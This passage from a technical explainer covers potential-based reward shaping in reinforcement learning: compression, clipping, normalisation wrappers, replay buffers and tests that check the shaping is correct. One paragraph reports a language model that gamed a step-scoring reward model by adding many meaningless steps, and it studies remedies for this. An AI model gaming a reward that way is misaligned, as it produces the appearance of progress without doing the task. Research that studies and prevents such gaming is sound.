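A learner can limit the size of the numbers in its network without changing the reward. Pohlen and colleagues store a compressed version of each Q-value, h(Q), where

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z.

The compression turns a value of 100 into about 10. To compute a new target, the learner first undoes the compression on its value estimate for the next state. It then multiplies the result by γ, adds the full reward and compresses the sum. Because the addition happens in the original units, the potentials cancel as usual.

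If the environment has no randomness, the learner provably converges to h(Q), where Q is the true optimal Q-function. Because h is strictly increasing, the best action doesn't change. With correct shaping, the network learns h(Q − Φ), and the guarantee still holds.

Randomness weakens the guarantee, because the average of compressed values differs from the compressed average. Suppose an agent can end the episode with either a certain reward of 4 or an even chance of 0 or 10, which averages 5. The gamble's average compressed value is 1.21, compared with 1.28 for the certain reward, so the agent turns the gamble down. Correct shaping with a potential of 10 subtracts 10 from every outcome before compression. The certain reward then has a value of −1.71 and the gamble −1.21, so the agent takes the gamble. Shaping corrects the choice here, but with other rewards it could make the agent switch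 from the better option to the worse one.

Symlog can serve the same purpose. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the paper on the agent DreamerV3, applies it to the quantities a network has to predict. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) uses it in PPO. The critic learns the symlog of the return, and the program reverses the transformation before using the critic's estimate, so the return still contains full-sized rewards. For returns that vary at random, DreamerV3's critic predicts the probability of each value in a set and averages the values, weighted by those probabilities, which avoids the error in the gambling example.

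Pop-Art rescales its targets to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Whenever the scale changes, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions stay the same in the original units. The rescaling is linear, so it doesn't change the ranking of the actions.

### Clip the task reward first

A program that needs clipping should apply it to the task reward alone and then add the shaping term:

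`reward = clip(task_reward, -1, 1) + gamma * phi_next - phi`

The clipping wrapper goes inside the shaping wrapper. The proof of policy invariance then applies with the clipped reward as the task reward, so shaping doesn't change which policies are best for the clipped task. However, shaping can't restore the differences in reward size that clipping removed. In the bowling game, a potential based on the number of pins might guide early training towards better throws, but hitting one pin would still earn the same clipped reward as hitting ten.

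The sum can now exceed 1, but a programmer can always keep it small by scaling down the potential. If the potentials, including the terminal zero, span a range of at most 1, each shaping term lies between −1 and 1 and the total between −2 and 2. Multiplying the task reward by a small constant instead of clipping it, as *Go-Explore* did for Pitfall, also preserves the original task.

Clipping the potential itself is also safe if the program does this before taking the difference, because the clipped potential is still a potential. The agent loses guidance between states whose potentials are beyond the limit, but the shaping terms still cancel.

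*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) uses this order to train a language model on mathematics problems. A second model scored each step of a solution, and the language model learned to collect these scores by adding many short, meaningless steps. One remedy subtracts a threshold from each score and sets anything above zero to zero. Another replaces each score with the difference between it and the next one. The combined version clips first and then takes differences, so the intermediate scores still cancel and padding the solution can't raise the total. This isn't exact potential-based shaping, because the first step's score remains in the total and depends on what the model wrote.

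The test used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a standard set of mathematics problems. Training only on whether the answer was correct gave an accuracy of 30.6%. Adding the raw step scores reduced it to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. Clipping alone gave 30.3%, differences alone 30.7% and the combination 31.4%. All three prevented the collapse, but even the combination was only 0.8 percentage points better than training without step scores.

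Moving the clipping wrapper doesn't help if another layer clips the reward again, as some normalisation wrappers do. Running a loop like the tower example through the complete reward code will reveal this second clipping if the loop includes a fall large enough to reach the limit.

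## Normalising, centring and rescaling the shaped reward

Normalisation wrappers mainly rescale the reward, though they often clip it too. "Normalising" can refer to several operations, including multiplying the reward by a fixed number, subtracting its average and dividing it by a scale that is updated during training. A fixed scale does not harm shaping. Subtracting the average can change the task if episodes can end, and a changing scale stops the potentials from cancelling until the scale settles.

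### Fixed scales

Multiplying the whole shaped reward by a fixed positive constant does not change the ranking of policies, but it can still affect training. For example, some algorithms give the agent a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, and scaling the other rewards changes the size of that bonus relative to them.

Multiplying only the shaping term is just as safe, because

cF = γ[cΦ(s′)] − cΦ(s),

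which is the correct shaping term for the potential cΦ. Any fixed c works, even a negative one, though a negative one guides the agent the wrong way. Scaling only the task reward by a positive constant a is safe too, since aR + F = a(R + F/a).

Hounwanou and colleagues state the guarantee for a weight of 1 on the shaping term, but it holds for every fixed weight. They tested it on a three-state task with four different potentials. The largest potentials were 10 to 20 times the size of the task's rewards and changed the starting state's value from 0.90 to −5.05, but the same policy stayed optimal. They seem to have kept the terminal state's potential instead of setting it to zero. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the starting value was 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, whereas a terminal potential of zero would have given −0.1. This did not change the optimal policy with the potentials they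 chose, but a terminal potential of −5 would have made never finishing the better policy.

### Subtracting the mean

Centring subtracts the average reward, m, from every reward. Over an episode of T steps this changes the discounted return by

−m(1 + γ + … + γ^{T−1}) = −m(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

Subtracting the mean reward m from every reward in an endless task changes the return of every policy by −m/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same. If episodes can end, the change depends on the episode length T. Subtracting a positive mean lowers the reward at each step, which favours short episodes, while subtracting a negative mean raises it and favours long ones.

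Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can finish a task in 10 steps for a reward of 1, or in 50 steps for a reward of 2. The 50-step plan gives an average reward of 0.04 per step.

| Plan | Task return | Centred with m = 0.04 | Centred with m = −0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish in 10 steps | 0.91 | 0.53 | 1.30 |
| Finish in 50 steps | 1.22 | −0.36 | 2.80 |
| Never finish | 0 | −4.00 | 4.00 |

Centring with the better plan's own average makes that plan look worse than the short one. The last column gives an example with shaping added. If the potential starts at 0 and averages 8 along the 50-step plan, the undiscounted sum of the shaping terms is −4, which lowers the average shaped reward to −0.04. The shaping is correct and leaves the table's task returns unchanged, but it reverses the direction in which centring pushes the agent, so the agent now does best by never finishing.

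Centring removes the whole objective from some tasks. In Mountain Car and Cart Pole, every step gives the same reward, so every centred reward is 0.

Centring is well justified in endless tasks. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) splits a policy's discounted value into its average reward divided by 1 − γ, which is the same in every state, and a remainder that differs between states. In the paper's example, an agent circles through three states and earns 3 once per lap. At γ = 0.99, the state values are all close to 100 and differ by about 2. After centring, they lie between −1.01 and 1.01, which makes them much easier for a learner to estimate. The paper limits the method to endless tasks.

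Centring works well with shaping. Correct shaping lowers a policy's average reward by (1 − γ) times the average potential of the states it visits. Once centring subtracts the new average, the learner estimates the original centred value minus the deviation of Φ(s) from the average potential. Adding a constant to the potential therefore doesn't change the learning problem.

A program can safely centre the rewards in an episodic task by subtracting m on every step except the last and m/(1 − γ) on the last. This lowers the return of every plan in the table by exactly 4. It is the potential-based version of a constant reward shift that Müller and Kudenko describe, with the terminal potential set to zero.

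### Dividing by a running scale

Most reward normalisers divide by an estimated standard deviation, σ_t, that changes as data comes in. The shaping term at step t then reaches the learner as

[γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)]/σ_t.

The potential of s_t enters the discounted sum twice. On arrival, at step t − 1, it contributes γ^tΦ(s_t)/σ_{t−1}. On departure, at step t, it contributes −γ^tΦ(s_t)/σ_t. What remains is

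γ^t(1/σ_{t−1} − 1/σ_t)Φ(s_t).

For example, an agent enters a state of potential 10 while the program multiplies rewards by 1, and leaves it when the program multiplies them by 1/2. It gains about 10 on entering and loses 5 on leaving, for a net gain of about 5. If the scale rose from 1/2 to 1 instead, the visit would produce a net loss of about 5.

Once σ stops changing, the bracket is zero and the potentials cancel as usual. If σ only rises or only falls until then, the leftover terms from the whole run add up to at most the largest absolute potential times the total change in 1/σ. In the example, this bound is 10 × 1/2 = 5, however long the agent stays in the state.

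How long the problem lasts depends on how the program estimates σ. If it uses all values since the start of training, a new value z standard deviations from the mean changes σ by a fraction of about (z² − 1)/(2n), where n is the number of values so far. With z = 2, this is 1% after 150 values and 0.015% after 10,000. Leaving out a discount of 0.99 introduces an error of 1% of the potential on every step. This error never fades, so it soon becomes the more serious one.

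If a program divides rewards by the standard deviation of the latest batch, the scale never stops changing, so some of the shaping reward fails to cancel. What remains mostly averages out and acts as noise if the changes in scale are unrelated to the agent's state, but it becomes a bias if the scale tends to rise or fall in certain states.

The same algebra applies when shaping is faded out during training. If a program multiplies F by a gradually decreasing weight w_t, each visit leaves an uncancelled term γ^t(w_{t−1} − w_t)Φ(s_t) in the return. Putting the weight inside the potential avoids this, because γw_{t+1}Φ(s′) − w_tΦ(s) is a valid shaping term for a potential that changes over time.

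A moving scale also affects the critic, which has to relearn its values in the new units. Suppose it has learned V − Φ at the scale σ_old and rewards now arrive at σ_new. The one-step error that PPO uses to judge an action then contains an extra

(1/σ_new − 1/σ_old)[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)].

A fraction of the shaping term therefore reappears in the agent's training signal until the critic adjusts. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that shaped and unshaped errors match only approximately when a program normalises the reward, and this extra term is the part of the mismatch that comes from shaping.

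### What the common wrappers do

The wrapper `VecNormalize` in Stable-Baselines3 handles several copies of an environment at once. On each step it does the following:

1. It keeps a copy of the original rewards.
2. For each environment, it multiplies a running sum by its own discount, 0.99 by default, and adds the new reward.
3. It updates its estimate of the variance of these sums.
4. It divides the new rewards by the square root of that variance and clips the results to the range −10 to 10.
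5. It resets the running sum to zero wherever an episode has ended.

The wrapper doesn't subtract the mean from the reward, although it does so for observations.

`NormalizeReward` in Gymnasium uses the same kind of running sum. It doesn't subtract the mean, as a comment in the code confirms, although the first line of the source file describes normalising rewards "to a mean and standard deviation". According to the documentation, the scale will be wrong if the wrapper is new or the policy has changed recently.

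| | `VecNormalize` | `NormalizeReward` |
|---|---|---|
| Divides by | Standard deviation of the running sum | Standard deviation of the running sum |
| Subtracts the mean | No | No |
| Clips the result | To ±10 by default | No |
| Its own discount | 0.99 by default | 0.99 by default |
| Clears the running sum | After the last step of any episode | Before adding the last reward, and not after a time limit |
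| Setting that freezes σ | `training = False`, which also freezes the observation statistics | `update_running_mean = False` |

The wrapper's own discount affects only σ, so a value that differs from γ_L changes the scale but leaves no permanent residual, unlike a wrong discount in the shaping term. The moving σ leaves the temporary residual derived above, and the clip can do permanent damage. Neither wrapper subtracts the mean, so neither adds a reward or penalty for episode length.

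The first few rewards need care because the variance estimate starts from almost no data. Another reinforcement learning library, lagom, leaves the first reward unchanged because dividing it would make it large enough to be clipped.

`VecNormalize` and `NormalizeReward` can scale the same reward very differently because of a small difference in how they keep the running sum. Suppose the only reward is 1 at the end of each 324-step episode. In `VecNormalize`, the running sum is 1 on one step in 324 and 0 on the others, so its standard deviation is about 1/√324. Dividing by this raises the goal reward to 18, which is then clipped to 10. In general, a lone reward of 1 every N steps is scaled to about √N, which exceeds the clip limit when N is above 100. `NormalizeReward` carries the last reward of one episode into the next episode's sum, which raises the standard deviation to 0.26, so the goal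 reward becomes 3.9.

Running normalisation also undoes the common precaution of scaling down the potential. Until the agent first reaches the goal, shaping may be its only reward. In that case, making the potential ten times smaller also makes σ ten times smaller, so the learner receives shaping rewards of the same size as before. The goal reward is then more likely to be clipped. If shaping alone gives the running sum a standard deviation of 0.02, the first goal reward of 1 is scaled up to nearly 50 and `VecNormalize` clips it to 10, which is equivalent to a goal reward of only 0.2 before scaling. The goal reward is clipped less as successes become more common and raise σ.

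A clip at ten standard deviations is still much milder than the Atari clip at ±1. If the potential rises steadily over a short episode, the running sum rises with it, and subtracting the potential on the last step gives a shaping term of only about four standard deviations, which is within the clip.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents with correct shaping inside `VecNormalize`, with mixed results. In the maze with lava, the shortest-path potential raised the average success score over training, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.56 to 0.84 with a 7 × 7 view and from 0.44 to 0.79 with a 5 × 5 view. In the maze without lava, it lowered the score with the 5 × 5 view from 0.94 to 0.65, because of the three runs that never learned. They name the scale of the shaping under `VecNormalize` as one possible cause, but didn't test it.

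Clipping probably didn't cause the failures. In the failed runs, nearly all the reward came from shaping, and judging by the scores of the timed-out episodes, the average potential was about −0.8. The running sum would then have had a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the wrapper would have multiplied rewards by about five. A goal reward near 1 would have become about 5, well below the limit of 10. Training the same agents with a fixed scale would show whether normalisation contributed to the failures.

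### Normalised advantages

PPO implementations often also normalise advantages. An advantage is an estimate of how much better an action was than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. The program typically subtracts the batch average from each advantage and divides by the batch's standard deviation. This happens after the potentials have cancelled, so it doesn't interfere with the cancellation as a running reward scale does.

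Subtracting the mean from advantages is also less risky than subtracting it from rewards. The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1, so raising or lowering every advantage by the same amount does not change the update on average. This is exact only for the first update on fresh data, because PPO then reuses the batch and limits how far each probability can move. Subtracting 0.04 from every reward, by contrast, lowers the return by 1.58 for an action that leads to 50 more steps, but by only 0.38 for one that leads to 10 more.

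GRPO, a popular method for training language models, has the model attempt the same task several times and standardises the total rewards within that group of attempts. Like an evolutionary algorithm, it compares undiscounted totals, so shaping is correct only if γ_S = 1, and correct shaping gives it no guidance.

A wrong discount affects the comparison between attempts, and group normalisation can magnify the error. Suppose two attempts both fail and earn a task reward of 0. Without shaping, both have an advantage of 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If the code shapes with γ_S = 0.99, and the attempts pass through 10 and 12 intermediate states of potential 1, their totals are −0.10 and −0.12, leaving out the starting potential they share. Standardising turns this difference of 0.02 into advantages of +1 and −1, so training favours the attempt that failed in fewer steps.

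*PGPO* (2026) adds potential differences to the advantages instead of to the rewards. It groups all visits to the same observation across several attempts at a task and sets the observation's potential to the average return that followed those visits. For each action, it computes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), standardises the result within the group for s, and adds it to an advantage computed from the returns.

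Standardising removes most of the shaping formula. Every action in a group starts from the same observation, so Φ(s) is the same for all of them and subtracting the mean removes it. Everything that remains is multiplied by γ, including the final reward that replaces Φ(s′) on the last step, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels γ (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Potentials of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 after three actions give standardised scores of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, whatever Φ(s) and γ are, and so would potentials of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52.

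An action therefore gets credit for reaching a promising state, and no later step takes that credit back. So the paper calls its potentials a training signal and does not claim the policy invariance of reward shaping. The method is closer to an ordinary critic, whose errors can mislead the agent, than to potential-based shaping, which preserves the optimal policy even when the potential is wrong.

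### Rewards in a replay buffer

A replay buffer that stores normalised rewards can keep an old scale in use long after σ has settled. A step stored early in training still gives the agent 10 for entering the state of potential 10, while recent steps subtract only 5 for leaving it. The learner receives the extra 5 whenever it replays the old step, until the buffer discards it. In Stable-Baselines3 the buffer holds a million steps by default.

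Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.off_policy_algorithm* shows how the library avoids this. When `VecNormalize` is in use, the buffer stores the original rewards and the library applies the current scale when it samples a batch, so every reward in the batch is scaled by the same σ. `NormalizeReward` does not avoid the problem, because it works inside the environment and the algorithm receives and stores only the normalised reward.

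Old potentials cause a larger error. If the code refreshes only the arrival potential of a stored step, the shaping term becomes

γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_old(s) = [γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_new(s)] + [Φ_new(s) − Φ_old(s)].

The last bracket rewards the agent for being in a state whose potential has risen. If the potential rose from 2 to 5, every mismatched step that starts in that state gets an extra reward of 3. By comparison, leaving out a discount of 0.99 would add only 0.05 per step at a potential of 5. With that discount, staying in the state forever appears to be worth an extra 300, as long as mismatched steps fill the buffer.

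Bahrpeyma separates three properties that programmers might want from stored rewards: the potentials pair up correctly, each step keeps the reward the agent actually received, and the critic's target doesn't move. Storing both original potentials achieves the first two. But a batch mixes steps from different versions of the potential, so an old step into a state and a recent step out of it no longer cancel, and the target still moves. Recomputing both potentials loses the original reward, and the target jumps with every update. Updating the potential only at intervals and emptying the buffer each time nearly achieves all three properties but discards data. Bahrpeyma found no controlled comparison of these choices.

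*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* recomputes the shaping rewards in the buffer whenever its learned potential changes, citing Devlin and Kudenko's theorem for changing potentials. Bahrpeyma points out that it is unclear from the description whether the code also recomputes the departure potential. If it does, the original theorem covers the agent's task between updates, but not the whole sequence of updates. If it doesn't, neither theorem applies. The paper's potentials lie between 0 and 0.9 and the goal reward is 1, so a mismatched pair of potentials could add or subtract almost the full goal reward in one step.

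### Whether normalisation matters for policy invariance

Bahrpeyma warns that normalising the combined reward during training can change the relative scale of the task reward and the shaping reward. He suggests monitoring and perhaps normalising the two separately, but calls this an implementation choice, not a condition for policy invariance.

The derivation supports his claim for a fixed positive scale, or a running scale that has settled. It contradicts the claim while the scale is still changing, when a program subtracts the mean in an episodic task, or when it clips rewards that exceed the limit. His statement of the theorem allows a "positive affine transformation" of the reward, which means multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. But he states the theorem for discounted tasks that never end, and adding a constant can change which policy is optimal once episodes can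 end.

His warning about relative scale also needs a small correction. Dividing R + F by σ_t keeps the ratio of R to F the same on that step, but it changes the weight of a shaping reward at one time relative to a task reward at another. Normalising F separately doesn't solve this, because its own moving scale leaves the same kind of residual.

### A safe order of operations

The residual disappears if the program normalises the task reward before it adds shaping. The learner then receives R/σ_t + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the potentials cancel however σ_t moves. The moving scale still affects the task reward, as it would without shaping, but shaping adds no further error. This suggests the following order:

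1. Clip or normalise the task reward alone.
2. Apply any scaling, squashing or clipping of the guidance to the potential itself, and then set terminal potentials to zero.
3. Compute the shaping term with the learner's own discount and add it.
4. Pass the sum on unchanged, or multiply it by a fixed positive constant. If the numbers are still awkward for the network, normalise the advantages or the critic's targets.

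In Gymnasium, this means nesting the wrappers as `ShapingWrapper(NormalizeReward(env))`, where `ShapingWrapper` is the programmer's own shaping code. The size of the potential should suit the normalised task reward, since normalisation may change a goal reward of 1 to 3.9 before it reaches the shaping wrapper.

With a replay buffer, the program should compute the whole shaped reward when it samples a batch, as it should when the discount changes. Every step in the batch then uses the same scale and the same version of the potential.

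In Stable-Baselines3, algorithms that use a replay buffer are an exception, because the buffer stores the reward as it was when it entered `VecNormalize`. Shaping added by a wrapper further out never reaches the buffer, so the agent trains without it, even with reward normalisation switched off. For these algorithms, the shaping has to go inside `VecNormalize`, where the common scale for each batch prevents the residual, and the user should set `clip_reward` high enough that it never takes effect. PPO learns directly from the rewards that the outermost wrapper returns, so shaping can go outside.

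If PPO's shaped reward has to pass through the normaliser, the user can collect statistics first and then freeze them, which makes σ a fixed scale. The collection period should include some successful episodes. Otherwise σ reflects only the shaping, and the scaled goal reward may be far too large.

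## Testing the reward signal before training

Most of the errors described so far show up in the reward signal, so a programmer can find them before training an agent. The five tests below compare the reward the learner receives with the reward that correct shaping would give it. They are ordered from least to most demanding.

The tests all use the same log. For each step, the programmer records the task reward R, the reward the learner finally receives, the potentials of the two states and whether the episode ended. The programmer has to record the received reward where the learner reads it, after the last wrapper, which for a learner with a replay buffer means in the sampled batch. Subtracting R from the received reward gives the shaping the learner receives. If the program clips the task reward on purpose before adding shaping, R is the clipped value.

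The test should read the discount γ_L from the learner. If it reads the discount from the shaping code instead, it compares γ_S with itself and passes no matter which discount the learner uses. It should also compute potentials from saved copies of the states, because some environments overwrite the same array on every step. A running normaliser has to be frozen before the test. If the program then multiplies rewards by a fixed k, the test should divide by k before subtracting R.

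### Adding up one episode

The simplest test is to add up the shaping terms from one episode, discounted with the learner's γ. The sum should equal γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), or −Φ(s_0) if the episode ended in a terminal state. The test needs only the first and last potentials, so it works even when the program can't log the ones in between.

Take route A from the first section, with potentials 2, 5 and 8 followed by a terminal state, and γ_L = 0.9. The sum should be −2. Several common faults change it:

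| Fault | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.2 | −8 | −2.00 |
| γ left out | 3 | 3 | −8 | −0.78 |
| Shaping clipped to [−1, 1] | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.09 |
| Mean of −1.1 subtracted | 3.6 | 3.3 | −6.9 | 0.98 |
| Old state overwritten before the code reads its potential | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Stored potential not reset after the last episode | 4.5 | 2.2 | −8 | 0.00 |

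The last fault occurs in wrappers that store the previous potential between steps. It doesn't appear until the second episode, so the test should run at least two consecutive episodes.

When an episode ends in a terminal state, the test must use zero as the last potential, even if the potential function returns another value. Otherwise a program that doesn't set terminal potentials to zero will pass. An episode cut short by a time limit needs a separate test run, with the last potential set to match how the learner treats the cut-off.

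One episode covers only the states it visits. A wrong discount also produces little error if the potentials in those states are close to zero, or if positive and negative values cancel. An episode that reaches the goal quickly may end before the error builds up, although an agent that lingers could collect it for hundreds of steps.

### Going round a loop

The next test sends the agent round a loop of n steps back to its starting state. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards should equal (γ^n − 1)Φ(s_0). The simplest loop is an action that leaves the state unchanged. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 10, repeating that action 100 times should give −6.34. If γ is missing from the shaping term, the sum is 0.

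The undiscounted shaping rewards around a loop add up to zero when γ is missing from the code, so a check for a zero sum would pass the faulty version and fail the correct one.

Loops are useful because an agent can repeat them and because the programmer can choose one that exposes a particular error. To expose clipping, the potential should rise in small steps and fall in one large step, as in the block tower, where the sum came to 1.94 instead of 0. A loop where the potential rises by 3 and immediately falls by 3 is a poor choice because clipping at ±1 turns its two terms into 1 and −1. Their discounted sum is 0.01, so a test with a loose tolerance would miss the error.

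A loop that starts at potential zero should sum to zero at any scale, so it can't detect a wrong scale on the whole reward. Loops also leave out terminal steps, and they miss clipping that happens only when a task reward and a shaping term occur on the same step.

### A test function and its tolerance

A loop is an episode that ends where it began, so one function can run both tests:

```python
def shaping_error(task, received, phi_first, phi_last, gamma):
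    # gamma: read from the learner, per decision
    # phi_last: 0 if the episode reached a terminal state
    total = 0.0
    for t in range(len(task)):
        total += gamma**t * (received[t] - task[t])
    expected = gamma**len(task) * phi_last - phi_first
    return total - expected

# hold one state, with potential phi, for 100 steps
error = shaping_error(task, received, phi, phi, learner.gamma)
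assert abs(error) < 0.1 * (1 - learner.gamma) * abs(phi)
```

If the code omits a discount of 0.99, the residual is 1% of the potential per step, so a tolerance of 0.1% of the potential easily distinguishes 0.99 from 1. If the potentials are between 0 and 1, the residual is at most 0.01, which is too small to detect reliably by comparing rewards to two decimal places.

Holding the state for longer makes the error easier to detect. As a share of the potential, it is:

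| Learner's discount | Shaping discount | Error after 1 step | Error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 (left out) | 0.010 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.57 |
| 0.999 | 1 (left out) | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | −0.009 | −0.86 |

The code scales the tolerance by 1 − γ_L because a fixed tolerance of 0.1% would be too loose for a single step at γ_L = 0.999.

Rounding is rarely a problem. Single-precision numbers hold about seven digits, so at a potential of 100 the rounding error is a few millionths, while omitting a discount of 0.99 adds 1 to the reward. Rounding can matter when the task reward is much larger than the potential. Near 10,000, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.001 apart, which is as large as the effect of omitting the same discount at a potential of 0.1. Running the test on steps without a task reward avoids this.

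### Recovering the discount by regression

The episode and loop tests show that something is wrong, but often not what. A regression can identify the fault from a batch of ordinary steps. Suppose the learner receives

k[R + γ_SΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + b,

where k is a scale and b a constant that some layer of code adds. Fitting the received reward to R, Φ(s′), Φ(s) and an intercept by least squares should then give the coefficients k, kγ_S and −k, with b as the intercept. Dividing the coefficient of Φ(s′) by that of Φ(s) and changing the sign gives γ_S. This test assumes no discount. It measures the one in the code, which the programmer then compares with the learner's.

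Here are five non-terminal steps from a program with unknown faults:

| R | Φ(s) | Φ(s′) | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 3 | 8 | 2.4 |
| −1 | 8 | 2 | −3.6 |

The third and fourth steps differ only in Φ(s′), which rises by 5 while the reward rises by 2.5, so the coefficient of Φ(s′) is 0.5. The full fit gives 0.5 for R, 0.5 for Φ(s′), −0.5 for Φ(s) and an intercept of −0.1, and it reproduces all five rewards exactly. The program therefore halves the reward and then subtracts 0.1 from it at every step. The halving is harmless, but the subtraction isn't if episodes can end. The shaping discount is 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the programmer left it out. With γ_S = 0.99, the coefficient of Φ(s′) would have been 0.495.

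Suppose the program also clips each reward to between −2 and 2, so the last two rewards become 2 and −2. The best fit then misses the first reward by 0.19, and its coefficients are useless. The coefficient of R falls from 0.5 to −0.01, and the implied shaping discount is 1.17. The programmer should therefore check the misfit before looking at the coefficients. With a larger batch, the programmer can recover the true values by dropping every step whose reward is exactly −2 or 2 and fitting again.

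If the coefficient of R differs from k, the program scales the task reward and the shaping term separately, which is safe as long as both scales are fixed and positive. If k changes between an early batch and a late one, a normaliser is still updating. If the rewards fit badly but none is at a limit, the two potentials may come from different versions of Φ, which happens when a replay buffer refreshes only one of them.

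The data have to vary enough for the fit to separate the coefficients. If every step earns a task reward of −1, the fit can't distinguish R from the intercept. If every step raises the potential by exactly 1, the fit can't separate Φ(s′), Φ(s) and the intercept. Adding some steps where the agent stands still or moves back solves the second problem.

Terminal steps need a separate check, because Φ(s′) should be zero there whatever the potential function returns. Dividing the received reward by k and then subtracting R should give −Φ(s). This check catches a nonzero terminal potential and code that overwrites the last reward.

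In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) compared two reward functions using a harder version of this fit, in which the potential is unknown. They adjusted a scale, a constant and a neural network for Φ until one reward matched the other as closely as possible. The method was unreliable, giving a distance of 0.58, on a scale meant to run from 0 to 1, between two rewards that differed only by shaping. The fit is much easier for a programmer who wrote the potential, because with Φ known it is linear and has an exact solution.

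### Removing the task reward

In the fourth test, the programmer sets the task reward to zero inside the environment, leaves every wrapper in place and runs several very different policies. Each policy's discounted return should be −Φ(s_0). The programmer doesn't need to average over many episodes, because the potentials cancel along every trajectory, even in a random environment.

Whether the test detects an error depends on which policies it runs. Suppose every non-terminal state has potential 1 and γ_L = 0.99. A policy that ends the episode on its first step earns a total discounted shaping reward of −1 whether or not the code includes the discount, so it can't reveal a missing discount. A policy that waits forever can, because it earns −1 with the discount and 0 without it. A useful set of policies includes one that ends the episode quickly, one that waits where the potential is high,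 one that waits where it is low and one that runs in circles.

When a waiting policy's run stops early, the test should subtract γ^TΦ(s_T) from the return. At γ = 0.99, this term is still about 4% of Φ(s_T) after 324 steps, and subtracting it avoids having to run the roughly 900 steps it takes to fall below 0.01%.

A more compute-intensive version of the test trains an agent on the shaping reward alone. Every policy should earn −Φ(s_0), so any policy that earns more exposes an error. Because training favours higher returns, it can find loops that the programmer didn't think of. The evidence has to come from the returns rather than the agent's behaviour, because the agent may repeat the same behaviour even when every action is equally good. The critic's estimates provide a second check, since they should approach −Φ(s).

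Like the loop test, this test does not detect clipping that happens only when a task reward is present. The frozen normaliser also needs a scale taken from runs that included the task reward.

### Solving a small problem exactly

The most thorough test is to compute the optimal Q-values with and without shaping on a problem small enough to solve completely, such as a maze with a few dozen squares. For every state and action, the shaped value Q′ minus the original value Q should be −Φ(s), and the best actions should be the same. The rewards for the shaped version should come from passing each transition through the real wrappers, because a reimplementation would not test them.

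*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes a terminal state as one that the agent never leaves and that gives zero reward. A solver can represent terminal states the same way. This also explains why terminal potentials are conventionally set to zero, because otherwise staying in a terminal state would earn a nonzero shaping reward of (γ − 1)Φ on every step.

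Checking only the best actions isn't enough. In the earlier example, the agent is beside a goal worth 1 and can finish or wait, with γ_L = 0.9. Without shaping, finishing is worth 1 and waiting one step is worth 0.9.

| Shaping | Q′ − Q for finishing | Q′ − Q for waiting | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, potential 2 | −2 | −2 | Finish |
| γ left out, potential 2 | −2 | −0.9 | Wait |
| γ left out, potential 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.45 | Finish |

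In the last row, the agent still acts correctly, but only because the potential is small. Comparing the Q-values reveals the fault before someone enlarges the potential and gets the result in the second row.

Hounwanou and colleagues checked only that the best policy in their three-state task stayed the same, so they didn't notice the terminal potential they seem to have kept. A comparison with −Φ would have revealed it.

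When γ is close to 1, the solver's tolerance must be much smaller than the error allowed in the Q-values. Value iteration, the usual method, updates its estimates in repeated sweeps and stops when no value changes by more than a tolerance ε. The remaining error can still be as large as εγ/(1 − γ), which is 99ε at γ = 0.99. To know the Q-values to within 0.0001, the programmer should therefore set ε to about 0.000001.

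A small test problem may not reproduce errors that occur in the real one. It is easy to leave out time limits, replay buffers and reward scales that change during training, and the potentials may be too small to reach a clipping limit. The exact test shows that the formula and the order of the wrappers are right, but the faster tests are still needed on the full program.

### Shaping as a gradient

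Each test covers only the steps it was run on. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) provides a theory of when a limited set of comparisons is enough. It represents states as points in a graph and possible transitions as arrows between them, with a discount γ attached to the graph. The gradient of a potential Φ assigns the number γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each arrow from s to s′. The discounted return along a trajectory corresponds to a line integral, which sums a quantity along a path.

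Lifting a weight takes the same energy by any route because gravity is the gradient of a potential, and physicists call such a force conservative. Jenner and colleagues call an added reward conservative if all infinite trajectories from the same state have the same discounted return. They prove that a bounded reward is conservative exactly when it is the gradient of some bounded potential. So a bounded added reward that is conservative must be correct shaping, even if nobody knows the potential.

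Jenner and colleagues also strengthen the converse that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. The original proof assumes that any state might lead directly to any other, which isn't true in a maze, where the agent can't jump between distant squares. Jenner and colleagues show that, even when the map rules out such jumps, correct shaping is the only bonus that preserves the best policies for every task reward and every environment that fits the map. Their result requires that, wherever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to them.

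Nobody can run every trajectory, but there is a local check. In physics, a quantity called the curl measures whether a force can do net work around a small loop. Jenner and colleagues define a version for rewards. They take two different two-step routes with the same start and end, which they call a diamond, and subtract one discounted total from the other. Correct shaping gives γ²Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_0) on both routes, so the difference is zero. With a wrong discount, it is

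(γ_S − γ_L) × (potential of one middle state − potential of the other).

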